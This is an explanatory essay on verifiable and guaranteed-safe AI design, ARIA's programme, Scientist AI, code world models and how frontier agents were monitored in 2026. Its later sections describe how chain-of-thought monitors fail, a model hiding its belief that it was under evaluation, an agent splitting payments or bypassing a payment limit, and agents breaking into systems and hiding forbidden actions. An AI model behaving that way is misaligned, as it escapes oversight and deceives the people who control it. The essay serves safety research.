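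This is less reassuring now that the systems writing software are often agents working through long tasks with little supervision. Readability alone is weak protection against a deliberate backdoor. A proof gives better protection, but only for the properties someone thought to state.

### Automating design

To make systems readable, Flint suggests studying how people alternate between construction and factorization, then automating some or all of that process so that it can use more computing power, as search does. He compares this to how aviation regulators approve an aircraft, relying on both tests and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. He argues that tests alone are not enough for an aircraft or an advanced AI system, though they may be for a simple product.

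DreamCoder and LILO automate a small part of this when they build libraries of functions, although LILO's descriptions are not always accurate.

One reader asked whether an artifact works because of its story or because it did well in an evaluation. If an optimizer searches for a model and a story together, the model may still work for reasons unrelated to the story. Flint answered that a story does not have to make anything work. An air conditioner runs without its manual, but an accurate manual is still useful. He agreed, however, that searching for pairs of models and stories would not be enough, because the search provides no basis for judging whether a story is accurate. He would instead build the artifact piece by piece and develop its story alongside it.

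Flint also acknowledged that automating design might amount to solving the whole problem of AI. He hoped it would be easier, since an automated designer would only have to match what machine learning can produce. Coding agents now do much of what he described for ordinary software, including dividing it into documented functions. They have not done it for systems as capable as themselves, and each agent depends on a neural network that gradient descent produced and whose design nobody can read.

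For some tasks, a readable design may not exist. One critic gave the example of networks that turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. A good solution may need more information about horses and zebras than a person can hold in mind at once, so someone could understand each part but not the whole.

Flint and another critic disagreed about how much certainty people need. Flint argued that some requirements must hold at every step, such as never pushing the Earth's temperature outside a survivable range, and that testing can't establish that they will. The other critic replied that it is better to build systems in which no single mistake is catastrophic. He also doubted that an AI's loyalty to its users works like a rule that each output either obeys or breaks, since its motives might shift only in some strange situation. If he is right, explicit structure is better suited to limiting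 what a system can do than to showing that its intentions are good.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework that would allow the AI itself to remain opaque. It has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a weaker assurance, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

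Suppose a robot starts ten steps from the edge of a platform. In the world model, each move takes it one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3. The specification requires the chance that it ever falls to be below 1 in 1,000. A certificate for this can be a function that measures the danger at a distance of $x$ steps:

$$V(x) = 2^{-x}$$

The danger is 1 at the edge and halves with each step away from it. Its average value after one move is

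$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{-(x+1)} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 2^{-(x-1)} = 2^{-x}$$

so the danger does not rise on average. By a standard theorem, the chance of ever reaching the edge is then no greater than the danger at the start, which is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The checker only has to confirm the equation, the starting value and the value at the edge. It does not matter how anyone found the function. For complicated systems, people can train a neural network to serve as the danger function, because checking such a function is much easier than finding one.

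The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the real chance of moving closer is 40%, the chance of falling is about 1 in 58. If it is 50%, the robot will eventually fall. If the model leaves out a person who might push the robot, the proof will still be valid but will be little evidence that the robot is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model only has to cover all the future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For example, the model could allow for any chance up to 40% that the robot moves closer to the edge. The function $(2/3)^x$ then works as a certificate, but the robot has to start at least 18 steps from the edge to meet the same requirement. This caution protects against a wrong number but not against an effect that nobody thought of, and research on causal graphs shows that hidden causes are hard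 to rule out from data.

### How ARIA changed its plans

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, is putting £59 million into related work. In its original plan, published in early 2024, ARIA hoped to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

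ARIA has since given up parts of that plan. Dalrymple, who then directed the work, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he canceled a strand to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the strand's £18 million went to tools for modeling and verification instead. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The work now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

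ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. But AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Developers went ahead without the guarantees, which is good evidence for the objection that explicit methods may not compete, but does not show that the guarantees are technically impossible.

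Cybersecurity suits these methods better than most subjects. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet rather than through dedicated wires. Everything a firewall receives is data in a known format, so its world model can be fairly small. An earlier US military research program also provides encouraging evidence. In that program, verified components, including seL4, held up under sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a manned helicopter.

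As AI takes over the work of finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to review. ARIA is therefore funding tools to show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This is sensible, since people in the capture-the-flag experiments rarely found the losing routes by themselves. Ammann leaves open how much the work depends on aligned and reliable AI models, and whether models will remain steerable through 2030. Even a sound checker that can reject a misaligned model's false proofs cannot correct a misleading specification that the model helped to write.

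### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals to pursue in the world. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so that the system would not treat its most probable theory as certain.

One proposed use is as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose it gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and under these theories the chance of harm is 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The overall estimate is

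$$0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5.3\%$$

Nearly all of the risk comes from the theory that Scientist AI rates least likely. A system that relied only on its best theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and might let the agent go ahead.

Explicit theories would let people see where a warning came from. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the correct theory is not among the candidates, and a neural network would probably do much of the proposing and weighing of theories. Scientist AI therefore shares a weakness with guaranteed safe AI, since both depend on somebody building a good model of the world.

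### World models written as code

Some AI systems already learn world models as programs. In WorldCoder, a language model writes Python code that describes what each action does and which outcomes earn a reward. The agent tries actions, compares the results with the code's predictions, and has the language model revise the code when they differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finished program needs no further calls to the language model. An ordinary planner can run it to simulate actions before the agent takes them.

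In tests on grid worlds and household planning tasks, WorldCoder, developed by Tang, Key and Ellis, needed less experience than standard deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that call a language model at every step. A later system, PoE-World, combines many small programs that each describe one regularity. From brief demonstrations, it learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge that also worked on new levels. Lehrach and colleagues used a language model to translate the written rules of games into Python and a planner to choose moves. Their system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games.

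These programs have practical advantages for oversight. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that code gives exactly reproducible predictions when run and can be formally verified, unlike a language model's own predictions. If a planner does something strange, a person can rerun its predictions and find the line of code responsible.

The code can still describe the environment incorrectly. In a puzzle where a character pushes boxes, an agent that has only ever pushed single boxes cannot tell whether two in a row will move, so two different programs fit everything it has seen. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) deals with a similar problem in learning physical motion, where sparse recordings often do not determine the right mechanism. Its language model writes 24 general mechanisms from standard mechanics and robotics before it sees any environment, and the system then fits their constants to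 data. This helps only if the true mechanism is among the 24.

Small errors also add up over a long plan. If a program predicts 99% of single steps correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all of the next 100 steps right only 37% of the time. *Mind-Studio* (2026) therefore checks its program several steps ahead, comparing the predicted image with the real Atari game pixel by pixel. A planner can make the problem worse by choosing actions whose benefits the program overestimates, much as AlphaEvolve exploited weak evaluators.

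Games have clear rules and allow unlimited retries, so these results are weak evidence about hospitals or stock markets. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that proposes many versions of an environment's code and keeps those that best explain recorded events. The same approach could help model a warehouse or a website. It would be much harder to use for an environment full of people, because their behavior doesn't follow a fixed set of rules.

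### How people oversee frontier agents in 2026

Oversight of the most capable agents relies mainly on watching them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning about what to do next, so that it can stop the agent before it causes harm. Developers combine this with ordinary security and network monitoring.

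A monitor of this kind needs no formal specification or world model. It can follow instructions in ordinary language to evaluate an agent on tasks as different as booking travel and writing software. However, this approach provides no guarantee. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

An agent's written reasoning is a kind of reported structure, because it gives an explicit account of how the agent reached its decision. It is more informative than comments in code, because an agent that works out a difficult plan in writing uses the text to do so. But the text can omit things, and nothing checks it the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in monitoring this reasoning, but warned that such monitoring misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

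That warning now looks justified. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make AI systems monitorable. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to Lindsey, one reason for concern is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

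This has increased interest in tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The method resembles the LINT score, with the model's internal activity in place of a program.

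Accurate rebuilding shows that the text contains information about the model's internal activity. It does not show that the words mean what a reader would take them to mean, because training could produce a private code between the two copies. The researchers acknowledge that training does not directly reward faithful or readable explanations. They found that the explanations became more informative during training, and they checked several examples with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

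In optimizer terms, these translations are post-hoc explanations. They have an important advantage over the explicit proposals because people can apply them to the most capable models without replacing anything. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Which jobs could a program take over?

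An explicit program can already replace an opaque agent if people can describe the inputs in advance and a short enough program performs about as well. Both conditions hold for sorting, compressing and converting files, and for many predictions from tables of data, such as who will repay a loan. They also hold for some scheduling and packing problems, simple machine controllers, and games whose rules fit in a program that a planner can use. An AI agent can still write the program, but it does not need to be involved each time someone uses it.

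For other jobs, a program can set limits while an opaque system makes the choices. Ammann describes controlling physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. If the main controller is a neural network running part of a power grid, the monitor can hand control to the simpler backup whenever the grid approaches a dangerous state. People can then certify the combination without understanding how the network makes its decisions, though they still need an accurate model of the grid.

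Explicit programs can only supplement agents that hold open-ended conversations, interpret images, do research or build large software systems. Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies, and a short program outside the agent refuses any payment above $500. Someone could prove that no single payment exceeds the limit, but the agent could still buy the wrong things or split a $5,000 purchase into ten payments. A daily limit would prevent the split purchase but not the bad choices, so the company would also want a monitor that checks what the agent buys and why.

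The payment program is useful only if the agent cannot get around it, for example by finding another way into the company's bank account. A proof about the program would not cover this unless the world model included the rest of the company's computer system. This is a practical concern because AI agents have recently broken into real systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.
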